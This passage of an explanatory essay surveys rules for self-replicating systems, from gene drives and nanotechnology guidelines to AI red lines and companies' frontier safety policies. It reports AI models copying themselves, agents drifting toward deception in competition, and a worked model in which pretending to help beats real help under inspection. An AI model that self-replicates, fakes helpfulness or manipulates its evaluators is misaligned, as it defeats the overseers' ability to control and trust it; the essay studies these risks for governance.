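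The limited version can still spread well at first. In 2020 Li and colleagues reported that up to 94% of offspring inherited split drives in *Aedes aegypti*, the mosquito that carries dengue. In 2024 Michelle Anderson and colleagues released another in caged populations of the same species, and the share of mosquitoes carrying it rose from 50% to as much as 89%. Neither experiment could test how far such a drive would spread outdoors.

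Buchman and colleagues (2018) engineered fruit flies whose offspring with ordinary flies often die, which puts whichever type is rarer at a disadvantage. The engineered flies took over laboratory populations when they started as well over about half of the flies, and disappeared when they started well below that share. People could therefore reverse a release by adding enough ordinary flies. Taxiarchi and colleagues (2021) bred mosquitoes with a protein that blocks gene drives. A single release of males carrying the protein saved caged populations from a drive that would otherwise have destroyed them.

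These results support the idea that designers can limit a replicator without making it useless, but such a limit might fail. In 2019, Noble and colleagues proposed chains of DNA pieces in which each piece helps the next one spread. They warned that a rare rearrangement of the DNA could let a piece help itself spread, which would remove the limit. Gene drives also spread only through mating, which makes them slower and easier to confine than a machine that can copy itself alone.

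### Rules for machines that nobody has built

The Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology nonprofit, turned many of these design limits into guidelines. The first version came out of a workshop in Monterey, California, in February 1999. According to Freitas and Merkle, who helped draft them, the central principle is that artificial replicators must not be able to replicate in a natural, uncontrolled environment. Other rules call for records of every replication, termination dates, and dependence on an artificial fuel or an outside broadcast.

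One rule, meant to prevent evolution, is that developers should encrypt a machine's description so that any copying error scrambles the whole plan. A machine with such an error couldn't build anything, so selection would have no working variants to favour. This should stop accidental change, but someone with the key could still redesign the machine.

The Foresight guidelines relied on voluntary compliance, with possible insurance discounts for companies that followed them. The guidelines were modeled on rules that biotechnologists adopted for genetic engineering in the 1970s, which privately funded laboratories have followed even where they did not have to. The nanotechnology company Zyvex endorsed the guidelines in 2000. By 2006 Jacobstein had rewritten them as scorecards on which companies and governments would rate themselves from 0 to 5.

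In 2003 the US House of Representatives passed a bill that called for a study of possible standards for self-replicating nanoscale machines, but the final law required only a study of whether molecular self-assembly was feasible. The physicist Freeman Dyson thought the guidelines might be slightly too cautious but, like the rules for genetic engineering, could be relaxed with experience, although no one has yet built a machine to test them on.

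### Rules for AI systems that copy themselves

In March 2024, researchers from China and Western countries met in Beijing and agreed on limits that AI should not cross. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*. The first limit in the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), is that no AI should be able to copy or improve itself, or make new systems of similar or greater ability, without explicit human approval and help.

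The statement calls on governments to register large AI models and training runs, and to allow companies into global markets only if their home country's rules pass an international audit. Developers would have to show, through tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs, that their systems will not cross the lines.

The red line is very strict because it concerns what a system is able to do. The experimenters in Palisade's demonstration had approved the copying, but the Qwen model did not need their help after the first instruction. Some models that anyone can download may therefore already cross the red line, if it is read literally. A rule against unauthorised copying would be easier to obey, but people could enforce it only after the copying had started.

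AI companies have their own policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that have published one. METR, which evaluates AI systems, found in 2024 that the early policies set thresholds for dangerous abilities, and lists autonomous replication among the examples. In several more recent policies, self-replication has a less definite place:

| Company | Treatment of self-replication |
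|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | None of its four thresholds is specifically for self-replication. They cover two levels of chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. |
| OpenAI | The highest of three loss-of-control tiers includes gaining resources and expanding against active countermeasures. |
| Google (April 2026) | The named levels cover weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research, and stealth and situational awareness. |
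| Meta | Loss of control is one of three areas of catastrophic risk. |

These descriptions come from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. A company without a separate threshold for self-replication may still test for it under another heading. For instance, Anthropic's researchers ran the experiments with television boxes.

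OpenAI also uses its framework to explain how it meets California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. The framework treats most of its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* places "Autonomous Replication and Adaptation" in a research category for abilities that could cause severe harm but do not yet meet the criteria for full tracking.

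Neither OpenAI's tiers nor Anthropic's thresholds specify a doubling time or a population size. A model that could expand against active countermeasures would reach OpenAI's highest tier whether it doubled every hour or every year, although yearly doubling would give people thousands of times longer to respond. OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. This definition seems to suit a sudden attack better than a population that spreads slowly across millions of household devices, each with a different owner.

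*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored every company below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and found that measures against loss of control mostly described open research. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), no company got higher than a C− for existential safety. Its reviewers objected to relying on methods for monitoring a model's reasoning because "detection is not prevention". Finney had made much the same objection to Freitas's plan for satellite surveillance.

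### Central control or measurable thresholds?

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry called in *PNAS* for much tighter control over the reproduction of AI systems. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's summary, people must control it centrally, and that control must be "absolute and complete" because any gap favours the systems that can escape through it.

The argument is right about selection, but nobody can meet that standard for models whose weights are already on thousands of private computers. Partial control is also more useful than the argument implies. Measures that halved the growth rate would favour any variant that could evade them, but they would also double the time people had to respond. That might be long enough to remove the population before such a variant became common.

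Rana and Singh accept the warning but object that regulators could not enforce it without knowing which systems it covers. Besides checking for the ingredients of evolution, they want developers to keep family records for each system, covering its prompts, memories, tools, merged models and settings. Their conditions for release include:

- no acquiring cloud computing without a person's involvement;
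- no self-deployment without supervision;
- a signature on every variant, which people can revoke;
- tests, specified in advance, of whether the system still shuts down in unfamiliar conditions.

They consider this urgent because systems such as Continual Harness let an agent revise its own prompt, skills and memory during a single uninterrupted run.

An inspector could check most of these conditions from bills, logs and signatures, without judging an AI's goals. Signatures resemble the broadcast architecture because a variant would stop working when people withdrew approval. But this works only on computers whose owners check signatures, so it wouldn't restrict a copy on a hijacked television box. The conditions also barely cover how many agents may run together. A limit on that number, like the one in population pacing, would address dangers that appear only in large groups.

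### Would the rules bind only careful people?

Jacobstein doubted that a ban on dangerous nanotechnology would work. Even a ban that was 99.99% effective could fail, because the few it didn't stop might build the machines anyway. Jacobstein cited two precedents: the treaty against biological weapons, which countries violated on a massive scale from the start, and the more successful limits on nuclear weapons, which need scarce materials. Rules that were too strict might also drive research underground and leave law-abiding countries less able to defend themselves.

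Such a ban would protect well against accidents but poorly against determined attackers. Suppose that 10,000 laboratories each have a one-in-10,000 chance per year of accidentally releasing a replicator. Without a ban, there would be about one release a year. If only one laboratory ignored the ban and was no more careless than the rest, there would be about one release every 10,000 years. But if that laboratory belonged to someone who wanted to cause harm and had a 10% chance of succeeding each year, the expected wait would be only ten years.

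The nuclear comparison suggests that rules work best when they apply to something scarce. Large AI models need data-centre processors, which few companies make and which are hard to hide in large numbers. If a small model could spread among televisions and ovens, regulators could not easily withhold anything it needed.

Competition weakens the rules even among companies that intend to follow them. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow the recommendations alone. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Google likewise says that some of its measures would protect society only if all relevant organisations provided similar protection. This is a reasonable argument for binding law, but each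 company can also use it as a reason to wait for the others.

### When penalties reward pretence

A rule that everybody obeyed could still favour unhelpful machines. In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, people restrict the copying of any AI they judge unhelpful, but 10% of their judgements are wrong. Helping people reduces a machine's growth by 10%. Pretending to help reduces it by 15% and always fools the inspectors, while escaping human control altogether reduces it by 20%. The table gives each type's growth as a share of what it would be without these reductions or any restrictions on copying.

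| Penalty for machines judged unhelpful | Openly unhelpful | Really helpful | Pretending | Escaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | **0.91** | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 30% | 0.73 | **0.87** | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.19 | 0.82 | **0.85** | 0.80 |

Actually helping is the best strategy only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. Below that range, machines do better by being unhelpful and accepting the penalty. Above it, inspectors' mistakes hurt helpful machines so much that pretending to help works better, because pretenders never face a penalty.

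More accurate inspection would solve the problem in this example. If inspectors were wrong only 5% of the time, real help would be the best policy at any penalty above about 11%, although at the maximum penalty it would be only slightly better than pretending. But if pretending took fewer resources than helping, no penalty would make real help the best policy. So before raising a penalty, regulators would need to know how often inspectors misjudge machines and how hard inspectors are to fool.

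Some experiments suggest that competition can favour pretence even without penalties. *Evolving Deception* (2026) reports tests in which six AI agents revised their own behaviour as they competed in 50 scenarios. The agents drifted towards deception, even where honest strategies could also succeed.

One remedy is to depend less on human judgement. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) presents a model in which an AI's success is the sum of its real ability and its skill at manipulating evaluators, and evolution increases both. Objective criteria could remove the advantage of deceiving people, though machines might still meet the criteria without doing what the designers wanted. Rules are therefore better based on facts that inspectors can check, such as how many copies are running and who pays for their computers, as long as the machines do not keep the records.
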